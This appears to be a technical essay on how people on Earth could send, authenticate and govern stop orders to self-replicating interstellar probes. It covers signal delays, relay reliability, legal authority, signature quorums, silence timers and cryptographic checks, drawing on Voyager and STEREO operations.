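Suppose the laser either fires or skips a flash each second, sending one bit per second. A stop order only has to select something the probe can already do, so 10,000 bits should be plenty, even with a long digital signature to show who sent it. Sending them takes 2.8 hours. An update has to include the new software itself. At the same rate, one megabyte takes 93 days and a gigabyte takes about 250 years.

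Errors widen the gap. Ludwig and Taylor report that a new error-correcting code cut the errors in Voyager's data from 5 bits in a thousand to one in a million. At that rate, a 10,000-bit order arrives without error 99 percent of the time, but a one-megabyte update does so only about once in 3,000 tries. Engineers would split the update into blocks, each with its own error check, but the probe may then need to request the bad blocks again, and at Alpha Centauri each request takes 8.8 years to answer. Sending everything several times from the start is simpler. In the 93 days it takes to send one megabyte, engineers could send the 10,000-bit stop order 800 times.

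A larger transmitter would help with both, and people on Earth can build one long after the probe has left. Ludwig and Taylor calculate that improvements to the ground stations let Voyager 2 send data from Neptune at 6.8 times the rate that the equipment of 1979–1981 would have allowed. Those improvements helped Earth receive data, but a bigger laser on Earth would similarly improve the link for sending orders. The probe's receiver usually stays as it was at launch, so it is worth designing generously.

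### Tuning, listening and replying

The stretching described earlier lowers the frequency of everything the probe receives from home. At 0.2c, frequencies fall to 0.82 of their original values, so the green flashes arrive orange, at 612 nanometers, and 1.22 seconds apart. This hardly matters for the laser if the designers chose the right filter, since the probe's speed could be off by 200 kilometers per second before the color fell outside the filter's range. A narrowband radio receiver needs closer tuning. Even Voyager 1, at 17 kilometers per second, receives commands about 120 kilohertz below their transmitted frequency, and Earth's motion around the Sun adds a larger shift that varies over the year.

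The receiver also has to be on. A probe short of power might listen for one day in every 30, and an order that passes during the other 29 is lost. If home has no reliable copy of the schedule, it has to repeat the order for the whole cycle plus the length of one message. At 0.2c, 30 days on board correspond to only 24.5 days of transmission from home, because of the same stretching.

The Voyagers decode commands in stages. The receiver locks onto the carrier, then a separate detector synchronizes its clock with the incoming bits and passes them to the command computer. An interstellar probe would need a similar system that keeps working when the main computer is faulty, since that is when operators are most likely to send an order.

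The probe's acknowledgement of the order is usually the weakest part of the link. Voyager transmits at about 23 watts, almost 900 times less than the station that commands it, and JPL's *NASA Spacecraft Embarks on Historic Journey Into Interstellar Space* puts the signal power reaching Earth at a fraction of a billion-billionth of a watt. Controllers can compensate with enormous receivers. But if no reply comes, they can't tell whether the probe missed the order, obeyed it with a dead transmitter, or broke down years earlier. A shutdown order makes this worse, because a probe that obeys it also goes silent. The probe should therefore confirm the order before it switches anything off, and controllers should keep repeating the order without waiting for a reply.

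### When an order breaks the link

A command can itself cut off contact with a probe. On July 21, 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a series of planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). Data stopped arriving, and ordinary commands no longer got through. By August 1, the Deep Space Network had detected the probe's carrier signal by combining several antennas. The signal was too faint to yield data, but it showed that the craft was operating and on course.

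Controllers then used the Canberra station, the only one of the network's three sites with a line of sight to Voyager 2, to "shout" an order to turn the antenna back. They had to wait 37 hours to find out whether it had worked. Data began arriving again on August 4, two weeks after the mistake.

The high-power command probably reached Voyager 2 because the probe receives at 2.1 gigahertz but sends its data at 8.4, and a dish's beam narrows as the frequency goes up. With the antenna two degrees off target, Earth was near the edge of the receiving beam but far outside the transmitting one, so extra power on the ground could still get a command through. Ludwig and Taylor mention that the network has a 400-kilowatt transmitter for the 2.1-gigahertz band, 20 times as powerful as the ground transmitter normally used for Voyager.

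JPL wasn't sure that the shout would succeed, but it could fall back on Voyager 2's automatic orientation reset, which happens several times a year and was next due on October 15. Without help from Earth, the probe would have been out of contact for 12 weeks.

For a probe at Alpha Centauri, this reserve would be the main remedy. Operators at home would notice the silence 4.4 years after the antenna turned away, and even a powerful signal sent immediately would take another 4.4 years to arrive. A reset that runs every few months would have fixed the problem long before then. It's worth having on any probe that operators may want to recall, provided that no single command can disable it.

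In the summer of 2026, engineers swapped three of Voyager 2's devices for others that need less power, then did the same on Voyager 1. Each craft still loses about 4 watts a year, and The Planetary Society expects Voyager 2 to have stopped working by the time it reaches one light-day, around 2035.

### Reaching copies that home can't find

The discussion so far has covered a single probe on a known course. A self-replicating probe picks targets for its copies after it arrives, and its senders learn of those targets only from its reports. The reports may be years old or incomplete, and a faulty probe may send none.

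Home could broadcast in every direction at once, but it would lose the benefit of a dish. To match the strength of Voyager's beam in every direction, home would have to radiate about 48 gigawatts, which would deliver only 16 bits per second at one light-day. The same rate at 1,000 light-years would take 6.4 × 10²¹ watts, about a sixty-thousandth of the Sun's output. If each settled probe built a receiving dish 100 times as wide as Voyager's, the required power would fall by a factor of 10,000, but it would still be tens of thousands of times what humanity uses. Much slower signaling would reduce it further.

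A probe that needs raw material to copy itself has to stop somewhere, so the order can be sent to a list of stars, which takes far less time. At 2.8 hours per star, one laser could send a stop order to 10,000 stars in a little over three years. At stars 100 light-years away, the signal would be about 500 times weaker than at Alpha Centauri, but mirrors 4.8 meters wide at both ends would offset the loss. The beam would still be only 0.4 AU across, so it could easily miss a probe mining an asteroid belt.

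A sweep like this also misses the copies that are between stars. In Barlow's fleet, a probe spends 10,000 years of each 11,000-year generation in flight, so at any time much of the newest generation may not be near any star on the list. Home would have to repeat the sweep for thousands of years, timing it so that each copy receives the order soon after reaching its star.

### Passing orders down the tree

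Each parent probe has a record of where it sent its copies, so in Barlow's relay tree, home only needs the addresses of the 10 to 100 colonies in the first level. Each transmission covers only one hop, up to 20 light-years for the first and up to 100 for later ones, which keeps the transmitters small.

Gertz and Marcy model a chain of about 420 small relays, spaced 0.01 light-years apart between the Sun and Alpha Centauri. They propose it as a way an alien probe in our solar system might report to its makers, but it would carry orders outward just as well. Each hop is 1/420 of the whole route, so by the inverse-square law each relay can send data about 176,000 times as fast as the same equipment could over the full distance. The chain would make even gigabyte updates routine, but it seems excessive for stop orders, which a single large laser can deliver without relays.

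Relays cost time, though. The total delay is

T = L/c + nw,

where L is the length of the route, n the number of relays and w the time that each holds the message. In Gertz and Marcy's chain, a delay of an hour per relay adds only two and a half weeks, but a day per relay adds 14 months. With Barlow's longer hops, the holding time matters only if it is very long. If every hop is 100 light-years, a colony 1,000 light-years away is ten hops from home, with nine relays in between, and holding the message for a year at each brings the delay to 1,009 years. But suppose every relay first asks its parent to confirm the order. Each confirmation takes 200 years, and the total rises to 2,800 years. In the faster fleet described earlier, with hops of 10 light-years and a generation every 30 years, the confirmations would add 1,980 years, which is 66 generations of unwanted copying. A relay should therefore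 forward a stop order as soon as its own checks are done.

The route through a tree is also rarely straight. If every hop runs at 30 degrees to the direct line, L is 15 percent longer, and the order takes about 1,155 years to reach a probe 1,000 light-years away, even if no relay delays it.

### Dead relays and spare paths

Gertz and Marcy recognize that losing one relay might bring down the whole link, so they propose that the relays on either side skip the dead one. The gap is then twice as wide, and the data rate falls to a quarter until the other relays move closer together. If each of the 420 relays has a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 66 percent. A chain that can skip a dead relay fails only when two neighbors are dead, so it has a 99.96 percent chance of working.

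Skipping is harder in Barlow's tree, where the 10 to 100 first-level colonies each found 1,000 to 10,000 others. If a first-level colony dies, all the colonies it founded are cut off, along with their descendants. That is a tenth of the fleet if there are ten first-level colonies and a hundredth if there are 100. Home could in principle send orders directly to the cut-off colonies, which are up to 120 light-years away (up to 20 to the dead colony and another 100 beyond it). But home needs to know where they are, and the dead colony may have had the only list, so a parent should report where its copies are going before they leave. A disobedient relay does the same damage as a dead one and may be harder to notice, since it can keep sending normal reports while it withholds the orders or, worse, replaces them with its own.

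The other remedy is to duplicate the paths. Gertz and Marcy suggest sending the same message by very many routes at once, one starting through Alpha Centauri and others through different nearby stars. If each relay works with probability r and a path has n of them, the path works with probability rⁿ, and at least one of k independent paths works with probability

1 − (1 − rⁿ)^k.

For a colony ten hops away, with nine relays on each path, this gives:

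| Independent paths | Order arrives if each relay is 95% reliable | Order arrives if each relay is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

It's better still to connect the paths along the way. Two separate paths of nine relays each, with each relay 95 percent reliable, succeed 86.3 percent of the time. If both relays at each stage instead send to both relays at the next, the order gets through unless both relays in some stage are dead. The same 18 relays then succeed (1 − 0.05²)⁹, or 97.8 percent, of the time, but each relay has to reach two targets and keep track of both. A tree has no such cross-links by default, since each colony has only one parent, so the designers would have to add them by having colonies listen to their neighbors as well.

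This arithmetic assumes that relays fail independently, but copies of one design may not. If there is a 2 percent chance that a shared fault has disabled forwarding throughout the fleet, adding paths can't raise the order's chance of getting through above 98 percent. People at home are also especially likely to want a recall when the copies share a fault. An order sent straight from home doesn't depend on any relay, so it's worth keeping a direct transmitter for stop orders, even if the sweep is slow and wasteful and the relay tree carries everything else.

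## Who may give the order, and what silence means

Whoever controls a transmitter that can stop a whole fleet has great power. States are already responsible for the spacecraft they launch, and people on the ground can stop some of those craft. But lawyers and engineers designed these arrangements for satellites and rockets, and less of their work applies to a probe light-years away than one might hope.

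### Shutdown authority today

Most of the law comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes every state responsible for its national activities in space, and private ventures need the state's "authorization and continuing supervision." The treaty sets no distance or date at which this duty ends, so a government that licenses a probe to Alpha Centauri presumably has to supervise it for the whole flight. But the treaty doesn't define supervision or require any means of stopping the craft, so a state that only read the probe's reports could probably claim to comply.

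Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that has a craft on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it in space and on celestial bodies. That state therefore has the best legal claim to send a recall, and others would struggle to justify sending one without its consent. The article doesn't guarantee that the craft can receive an order or specify which office within the state may give one.

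Copies are a harder case. Article VIII also preserves the ownership of launched objects, including those "landed or constructed on a celestial body." Lawyers could argue that this covers a probe built from an asteroid at another star, or that it doesn't because nobody on Earth launched the probe. Jurisdiction depends on registration, and the state will learn of a copy only years after its parent builds it. A launching state could reduce the doubt by declaring in advance that it will register every descendant.

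The treaty also binds states only weakly. Any party can withdraw on one year's notice, while a probe at 1 percent of light speed would take 424 years to reach Proxima Centauri. Amendments bind only the states that accept them, so a majority could not impose a recall authority on a launching state that objected. Liability under Article VII covers damage to other member states and their people, but not to a planet at another star, although Article IX does require states to avoid harmful contamination. States themselves may not last. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, dissolved before the treaty was 25 years old. Russia took its place, but other states that dissolve may not have so clear a successor.

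Radio law comes closer to requiring an off switch. Rule 22.1 in *Space services*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, requires satellites and other space stations to carry devices "to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever ITU regulations call for it. The rule is meant to end interference, so the command only has to turn off the transmitter. A self-replicating probe could comply and still go on building copies. A command would take at least 4.4 years to reach a probe at Alpha Centauri, so the transmitter could not be turned off any sooner. A probe that reports by laser may fall outside the rule, because ITU defines radio waves as those below 3,000 gigahertz and green light has a frequency of about 600,000 gigahertz.

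Compliance is uncertain even near Earth. ITU's *Cessation of emissions* (2003), a circular to member governments, warned that designers might not be routinely including a way to shut off a satellite's transmissions. IARU (2019), the international union of amateur radio operators, advises satellite builders to make the shut-off work independently of all other systems, which is good advice for interstellar probes too. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* rule also accepts a timer or a battery of limited life, so an American satellite can comply without receiving a command.

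Large rockets usually carry a flight termination system, which destroys the vehicle or cuts its thrust if it strays toward people. Traditionally, a range safety officer who doesn't answer to the mission's owner sends the command. Newer systems trigger automatically, using rules that engineers load before liftoff. Both kinds stop being available within minutes, once the rocket no longer threatens anyone on the ground, so they would cover only the very start of an interstellar probe's journey. Designers of a recall system could still borrow from them by giving the power to end the mission to someone independent of its owner and fixing the grounds for ending it in advance.

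### How many must agree

Barlow's fleet takes its instructions from "Earth," but Earth has many governments. The simplest choice is a single authority, such as the space agency that launched the probe. It can act quickly, and the probe never has to choose between rival commanders, but anyone who seizes that authority also controls the fleet.

The alternative is a quorum, a minimum number of holders who must sign an order before the probe will accept it. Cryptographic keys can make the probe enforce the rule by itself. Suppose there are seven holders. In any given century, each has a 5 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who would misuse the power. Each also has a 20 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a genuine order when one comes up. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how the two risks pull against each other:

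| Signatures needed, out of seven | Captured holders can issue an order | A genuine order fails for lack of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | under 1 in a billion | 79% |

Stop orders and updates can require different numbers of signatures. A wrongful stop order could lose at most the mission and whatever depends on it, while a wrongful update could give the fleet a new purpose, with no obvious limit to the harm. Three signatures for a stop and five for an update seems a reasonable starting point. The signers at home would then fail to agree on a needed update about one time in seven, but they could usually stop the probes while they tried again.

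Long flights make even three signatures look risky. A probe in Barlow's fleet can spend 10,000 years in flight, and a 0.38 percent risk per century gives a 31 percent chance over that time that captured holders could stop it. Requiring five signatures lowers that chance to 0.06 percent. Another option is to split the stop order in two. Two signatures might be enough to pause the building of copies for a century, while a permanent shutdown would need five. For colonies within 20 light-years, a century leaves time for a report, a debate and a reply. A faction could keep renewing the pause, but only while it stayed in power.

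These figures assume that the holders fall or fail independently. Seven institutions on one planet might all fall to the same war or ideology, and then the quorum would give no protection. Spreading them over several worlds would help, but it would slow decisions. Just sending a proposal from Earth to a holder at Alpha Centauri and getting a signature back takes 8.8 years.

### Handing authority on

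No human holder will outlive the flight, so authority has to belong to an office and pass from one occupant to the next. If each term lasts 20 years, a 10,000-year flight spans 500 handovers. Suppose each handover has a 99.9 percent chance of producing a legitimate successor whose orders the probe can recognize. The chance that one line of holders survives all 500 is 61 percent. With seven separate lines, the chance that at least three survive is 91 percent, but the chance that at least five survive is 43 percent. If stopping the probe takes three holders and updating it takes five, the power to update would probably be lost first. The remaining holders could appoint replacements for a broken line, but a faction with enough votes could use the same procedure to fill the quorum with its allies.

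The forum post *Far Coordination* considers how a parent civilization and a distant colony could keep making compatible decisions. It suggests training successors in the values and methods of the people they replace, and aligning terms of office at both ends so that new leaders begin by comparing notes. The two sides could also share a constitution, either frozen or amended each time they synchronize. A frozen constitution works at any distance, but the post warns that rulers bound by frozen values may come to seem archaic or even dystopian to the people they govern. Amending it only works if the colony is close enough for regular contact, perhaps every hundred years for Alpha Centauri. A recall authority faces much the same choice. Fixed rules are easy for a probe to check a thousand years later, but they may name institutions that no longer exist.

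A probe might also hear from two governments that each claim to be the rightful successor, for example during a civil war. It can't investigate their claims, and the war may be over before it could ask. It could accept a stop order from either side but refuse updates from both until one concedes. That would make it easy for a false claimant to halt the mission but hard for anyone to take it over.

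### For and against a strong recall power

The people who launch a probe know less about its destination than their successors will, and perhaps less about right and wrong. Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government had the power to lock in a legal code indefinitely. If nobody can recall a fleet of probes, the people who first sent it have something close to that power over every system it reaches.

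However, a strong recall power is also worth stealing. Forethought warns that if a binding code for distant colonies is too easy to update, rogue actors will alter it, and that if every enforcement system is identical, one bug endangers all of them. A universal stop order has both weaknesses. It becomes more dangerous once nearby settlers depend on a probe's factory for power or air, because whoever holds the order can threaten them without sending it. Designers could limit this threat by having the order halt replication and launches but not life support.

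In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford replies to Daniel Deudney, who argues that some parts of space expansion are so dangerous that future generations must avoid them. Crawford thinks suitable institutions could reduce many of the risks, including the extraterrestrial tyranny that Charles Cockell has warned of. A recall authority could restrain a dangerous fleet or serve a tyrant, depending on who runs it. How many parties must approve an order matters more than the equipment that transmits it. If a single party controls recall, Deudney's pessimism seems fairly reasonable.

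Recall orders also rest on old information. Suppose a probe 20 light-years away reports a faulty assembler and then repairs it within a month. Home may send a stop order in good faith, but the order will arrive 40 years after the report and halt a healthy machine. One remedy is a conditional order, such as "stop if the assembler still fails its self-test." A faulty probe may check the condition incorrectly, so conditions should be simple enough for a separate circuit to check. Old information is less of a problem for stop orders than for updates, because ceasing to replicate is rarely disastrous, whatever has changed since. Shutting down a probe just before it brakes is an exception.

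### Governing by slow post

Governments have ruled distant places through slow messages before. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that under the old empires a command could arrive after the facts had changed, and predicts that jurisdiction will also weaken with distance in space. Kevin Kohler, cited by Forethought, roughly estimates that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. It is unclear how quickly cohesion declines with longer delays.

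Marchetti and Ausubel find a much shorter limit in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*. They studied 20 empires, counting a territory as controlled if the sovereign collected taxes there, and found that empires stop growing at about 14 days' travel from the capital. Persian couriers could reach the most remote areas in about 15 days. Russia sold Alaska, which was too far away, and later built the Trans-Siberian Railway partly so that messengers could reach Vladivostok in two weeks. Britain and Spain held land beyond the limit by ruling through viceroys, which Marchetti and Ausubel call a "weak and dangerous solution."

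The two figures are compatible if they measure different things. Two weeks may be roughly the limit for ruling directly, while three months may be a delay at which ruling through a deputy still worked. At light speed, these delays correspond to distances of 0.04 and 0.25 light-years. A probe travelling at 0.2c passes these distances about ten weeks and 15 months after launch, and a probe at 0.01c passes them after about four years and 25 years. At Alpha Centauri, the delay is about 18 times the three-month figure. If this interpretation is right, every interstellar probe will have to act as a deputy for nearly all of its working life, and its designers should expect to delegate decisions to it.

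But the comparison is loose. Marchetti and Ausubel attribute the two-week limit to a monthly renewal of hierarchy, which they trace to the lunar cycle and human fertility. That explanation is speculative and would hardly apply to machines. The three-month figure may partly reflect the size of the Earth, since few places were much farther away than that by ship. Spain also exceeded it for over two centuries, governing the Philippines through Mexico even though the eastward Pacific crossing alone usually took four months or more.

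Enforcement also differs. The ship that carried a king's letter could also carry his soldiers, so a governor who ignored the letter risked their arrival on the next ship. Home's signals travel faster than anything it could send to enforce them, and a probe that disobeys at 0.2c may be out of reach for decades. But a probe need not have a governor's ambitions. A simple machine built to obey might keep following orders across delays that no empire survived, so the historical record is probably a better guide to settlers and highly intelligent probes than to a basic Explorer.

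### What a probe does when home goes quiet

Authority over a probe also covers what the probe does when no orders arrive. A silence rule can require it to try to restore contact, carry on, or stop.

Real spacecraft mostly try to restore contact. NASA's two nearly identical STEREO observatories, launched in 2006, orbit the Sun. *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase*, by Ossing, Wilson and colleagues, describes two command-loss timers on each. After launch, operators can change or disable the software timer but not the hardware timer. If no command arrives for 72.332 hours, the hardware timer shuts down the science instruments, reboots the computers and the radio, and switches off the camera that finds direction from the stars. It does this because a restart may clear whatever is blocking commands. Operators can keep the timers from running out without ordering anything in particular.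 A NASA status report (2014) mentions commands that did nothing except reset the software timer, then set to 60 hours.

The fixed limit suited the weeks after launch, when the craft might need a maneuver every few days. Eight years later it became a hazard, because the Sun was about to block communication with the Ahead craft for three and a half months, during which the timer would force 35 restarts on aging hardware. The team rehearsed by deliberately going silent. According to SpaceRef, the test on the other craft, Behind, began on September 27, 2014, and the timer was due to fire on October 1. The team lost contact during the test. That October, NASA (2014) reported that engineers had stopped sending commands for three more days so that the timer would fire again. They did not detect the craft's carrier signal again for 22 months, according to SpaceWar's *NASA Establishes Contact With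 STEREO Mission*. A rule meant to protect the link can therefore put it at risk. No software fault or intruder can switch off an unchangeable timer, but its designers have to guess what the craft will need years later, or centuries later for an interstellar probe.

The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* includes an onboard sequence that continues the mission if the craft can no longer receive commands. Voyager 2 needed such a fallback early, because one of its receivers failed in 1978. *Backup mission load* describes the version that controllers sent after the Jupiter flyby, when Uranus was still about seven years away. It would have had the craft collect a minimum of observations at Saturn and Uranus and transmit them to Earth without further orders. Continuing the mission when commands stop is a poor rule for a probe that replicates itself, though it is sensible for a craft that can do no harm.

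Barlow proposes treating a long silence from Earth as an order to stop building self-replicating probes. If humanity dies out or loses interest, the simplest choices are to continue anyway or to abandon further exploration, and Barlow picks the latter. Every 100 years, the Level 1 colonies send Earth the question "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a positive answer, they mothball the project and send instructions down the relay tree that no colony is to build any more of the probes.

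The rule suits Barlow's slow fleet, where a thousand years is about the time a new colony needs to build its factory and less than a tenth of a generation. In the faster fleet described earlier, with a generation every 30 years, the same wait would allow 33 generations of unsupervised copying. Fleets with shorter generations need shorter time limits, but the limit can't be shorter than the time a question and its answer take to travel.

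Another weakness is that only the Level 1 colonies question Earth. If one of them dies, its descendants never receive the order to stop and may keep building. It would be safer to give every colony its own timer and pass Earth's "yes" down the tree. The timer should run from the moment the message arrives. If it ran from the date of sending, a colony 1,000 light-years away would receive each "yes" already a thousand years old and would have to stop at once. But timing from arrival means distant colonies stop late. A colony 1,000 light-years away would go on for 2,000 years after Earth fell silent for good.

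### How long to wait

A short limit may end a healthy mission because a few messages got lost, while a long one lets a faulty mission run on after home is gone. Let p be the chance that one exchange fails, whether the question or the answer goes missing. If failures are independent, the chance that n exchanges in a row all fail is

pⁿ.

Barlow's rule allows about ten exchanges before the limit. Even if half of them fail, the chance of ten straight failures is only 1 in 1,024. But exploring the galaxy takes about ten million years, and in that time a colony asks its question 100,000 times. The expected number of false stops over N exchanges is roughly N(1 − p)pⁿ, which gives:

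| Chance that one exchange fails | Ten given exchanges all fail | At least one false stop in ten million years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 110,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 10 million | 0.8% |
| 30% | 1 in 170,000 | 34% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | almost certain |

Asking every 50 years instead of every 100 allows 20 attempts in the same 1,000 years. At a 30 percent failure rate, this reduces the long-run risk from 34 percent to about 1 in 200,000 without giving a faulty fleet any extra time.

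If a "yes" needs a quorum of five signatures out of seven, the earlier figures imply that home will fail to produce one 15 percent of the time, even if no message is lost. Any three holders could also end the mission by refusing to sign. Requiring only three signatures cuts the failure rate to about half a percent, but it makes it easier for captured holders to keep a bad mission going. A valid stop order should therefore override a "yes."

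If the interval between questions is fixed, designers have to decide how many failures to tolerate. Waiting for one more exchange lowers the chance of a false stop by pⁿ(1 − p). It is worth doing as long as

W × pⁿ(1 − p) > H,

where W is the value of the healthy mission and H is the expected harm from letting the colony run unsupervised for another interval. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that home is gone and the fleet is faulty, and that such a fleet does damage worth a tenth of W per century. H is then W/100,000. With a question every century, the colony should give up after five failures if p is 10 percent, after ten if p is 30 percent and after 16 if p is 50 percent. Barlow's ten is therefore about right for a fairly poor link. If the harm were a hundred times greater, as it might be for a fleet that copies itself quickly, the colony with the 30 percent link should stop after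 six. The inputs are guesses, but the answer isn't very sensitive to them, because each further attempt cuts the risk of a false stop so sharply.

### When one cause blocks every message

All of this assumes that attempts fail independently, and often they don't. In the late 1990s, Voyager 2 went silent for 66 hours. According to *Voyager 2's silent scare*, engineers sent 720 commands to make it transmit again, and the craft later reported receiving only 19. With an independent 90 percent chance of each command getting through, about 648 would have arrived. A single problem on board was probably blocking nearly all of them, so sending more commands during those hours did little good.

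If c is the chance that a single cause blocks every exchange before the limit, the chance of a false stop becomes

c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

With c at 1 percent and p at 10 percent, ten attempts bring the total down to just over 1 percent, and a thousand would leave it there. A dead relay has this effect on every colony behind it. Under the safer version of Barlow's rule, those colonies would all stop after 1,000 years even though Earth was still answering. Jamming does the same on purpose and bypasses the quorum, because a faction that cannot collect three signatures for a stop order can still stop the colonies by blocking the "yes" for long enough.

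The long limit gives some protection against jamming. A jammer would have to block signals for 1,000 years to stop one of Barlow's colonies, but only three days to trigger a timer like STEREO's. Attempts to contact home should also be far enough apart to outlast an ordinary breakdown, and should use different routes. Ten unanswered questions over a thousand years, some sent through a neighboring colony, are much better evidence that home is gone than 720 in one weekend.

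A colony can also respond in stages. After two or three missed answers, it could restart its receiver, search for Earth's signal again and ask its neighbors whether they have heard anything. After five, it could keep building probes but not launch them. It would mothball the factory only after ten. If it leaves a receiver running, a late "yes" can start the work again, and the mistaken stop will have delayed the mission by some centuries rather than ended it.

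## How a probe can tell that an order is genuine

A probe has to check that a stop order is genuine before obeying it, because the order can end a fleet. It also has to check a "yes" from Earth, which can keep the fleet building for another century. It can't just ask Earth to confirm, because the answer would take years to arrive and whoever forged the order might forge the answer too.

The probe has to check that the order came from home, that nobody changed it on the way, that it is current, and that it is meant for this probe. Without the last two checks, anyone who recorded an order shutting down a faulty probe could resend it to shut down a healthy one, or the same probe after a repair. Key and signature sizes below come from the published specifications, and other figures are original calculations unless a source is named.

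### A shared secret

The older method relies on a secret that both sides hold. Before launch, home stores a random 256-bit key in the probe and keeps a copy. To send an order, home uses a fixed calculation to turn the key and the order into a short tag, called a message authentication code, then transmits the order and the tag. The probe repeats the calculation with its copy of the key and accepts the order only if the tags match. A forger without the key can only guess the tag. If the tag is 128 bits long and the link carries one bit per second, a forger could send about 2.5 billion guesses in 10,000 years, and the chance that any of them would work is about 2⁻⁹⁷.

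Most spacecraft that authenticate their commands use Space Data Link Security (SDLS), a protocol from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common formats. SDLS adds a security header and trailer to the blocks of data that carry commands, as ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016) describes. According to *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a draft internet standard, established defense and agency missions use SDLS with keys installed in advance, but many older, commercial and small craft still use links with no authentication. CCSDS also has a standard for the algorithms, but ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2015) doesn't cover how the shared secret key is distributed and managed. A satellite operator can arrange that before launch, but a probe that builds copies of itself has to give each one a key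 far from Earth.

If all the copies share one key, anyone who captures and opens a single probe can issue valid orders to the rest. Separate keys limit the damage, but home is too far away to supply them in time, so each parent has to create the keys for its offspring. Capturing one of ten first-level colonies in Barlow's fleet could then expose a tenth of all the probes, unless the colony had erased those keys after reporting them home. Separate keys also make fleet-wide orders very long, because home has to attach a different tag for each probe. A million 256-bit tags take eight years to send at one bit per second.

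### Digital signatures

A digital signature avoids these problems because the key that checks an order is different from the key that signs it:

1. Home generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and stores the public key in every probe.
2. Home runs the order through a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a fixed-length number, here 256 bits. The calculation is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.
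3. Home uses the private key and the hash to compute a signature, and sends it with the order.
4. The probe hashes the order it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

The public key cannot produce signatures, so a captor who takes a probe apart finds nothing to sign orders with, and every copy of the probe can carry the same key. The captor can still replace the key in that one probe, which is a form of hijacking. A valid signature proves that the signer had the private key, but not that the signer had any right to it.

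The address belongs inside the signed part of the order. In a relay tree, it can be the probe's line of descent. Address 3.17.204 would refer to the 204th copy made by the 17th copy of home's third probe, and an order to "3.17 and below" would cover that 17th copy and all its descendants.

### A stop code that works once

A stop order doesn't need a signature. Home picks a random 256-bit number s, keeps it secret, and stores only its hash, H(s), in each probe. Every copy inherits the hash. To stop the fleet, home broadcasts s. Each probe hashes the number it receives and stops building if the result matches the stored hash.

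Someone who has opened a probe knows H(s) but still has to find a number that produces it. With a sound hash function, that means guessing. A billion guesses a second for ten billion years comes to

10⁹ × 3.16 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ ≈ 2⁸⁸

tries. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, so the chance of success is about 2⁻¹⁶⁸, or 1 in 4 × 10⁵⁰. A quantum computer could do better with Grover's search algorithm, whose chance of success grows with the square of the number of steps. At the same pace, and over the same ten billion years, the chance would still be only about 2⁻⁷⁸.

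The code is also short enough to send in just over four minutes at one bit per second, so the sweep of 10,000 stars described earlier would take a month instead of three years.

Anyone can safely relay the code, including people the senders don't trust, and it doesn't need to stay secret once it has been sent. The code has only one meaning, so a relay can't turn it into a different order, and an altered code fails the check. A relay can run the same check before using power to forward the code. A hostile relay can withhold the code, but it may still reach the probe by another route.

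Anyone who learns the code s before home sends it can stop the entire fleet. Home can send a replacement hash after a leak, but it travels no faster than the stolen code and may arrive too late. If home loses s, nobody can use this method. Home can keep several copies in different places and test them at any time by hashing them, but each extra copy makes theft more likely.

If the whole fleet shares one code, home also cannot stop some probes without stopping all of them. It could instead give each first-level probe a list of 10,000 hashes (only 320 kilobytes) to hand out among its copies. Home could then stop a single colony, if it learns which colony has which hash. A probe that resumes work after a stop needs a new hash, delivered in a signed update, because by then everyone knows the old code.

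### Old orders and unreliable clocks

A signature stays valid indefinitely, so an order to pause that someone recorded in year 50 would still pass the check if it were resent in year 500. The usual remedy is to include a sequence number in the signed part of the message. The probe stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number isn't higher. ESA, the European Space Agency, lists this as the protection SDLS offers against replay. *spacedls 0.4.0*, a software version of the protocol, also rejects numbers too far ahead of the last one. With that limit, an interstellar probe whose receiver had been off for a century might refuse every later order, so it needs to allow a very large gap or have no limit at all. A 64-bit counter wouldn't run out for 585 billion years at one order per second.

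A probe cannot tell from a sequence number that someone has held back an order. If a hostile relay keeps order 12 for 300 years and then delivers it, the number may still be new to the probe. The order therefore also needs a date, and the probe needs a clock to check it against.

Clock drift is a fairly small problem. A clock that gains or loses one part in a million is off by less than four days after 10,000 years. Time dilation has a larger but predictable effect. On the flight to Proxima Centauri at 0.2c, the clock on board falls about five months behind clocks at home, and at 0.99c it falls 3.7 years behind in a flight of 4.3 years. The probe can correct for this if it measures its own speed accurately. At 0.2c, an error of 200 kilometers per second shifts the date by only about a day.

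If a power failure stops a probe's clock, the probe may be unable to tell whether it was off for a month or a century. It can take the date on the newest valid message, add the signal's travel time, and treat the result as the earliest possible current date. It can then check whether later messages are too old to accept. An update dated year 100 should reach a probe 20 light-years away in year 120. The probe might allow a few extra years for relays, but should reject the update if it arrives in year 400. Stop orders probably shouldn't expire, because they usually do little harm when late.

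A colony that can wait for an answer doesn't need a clock to check that the answer is new. It puts a new random number in its question, and home signs a reply containing the same number, which shows that the reply was written after the question. This suits Barlow's "Shall we continue?" well, because otherwise someone could keep replaying an old "yes" after home has gone. A first-level colony gets its answer within about 40 years.

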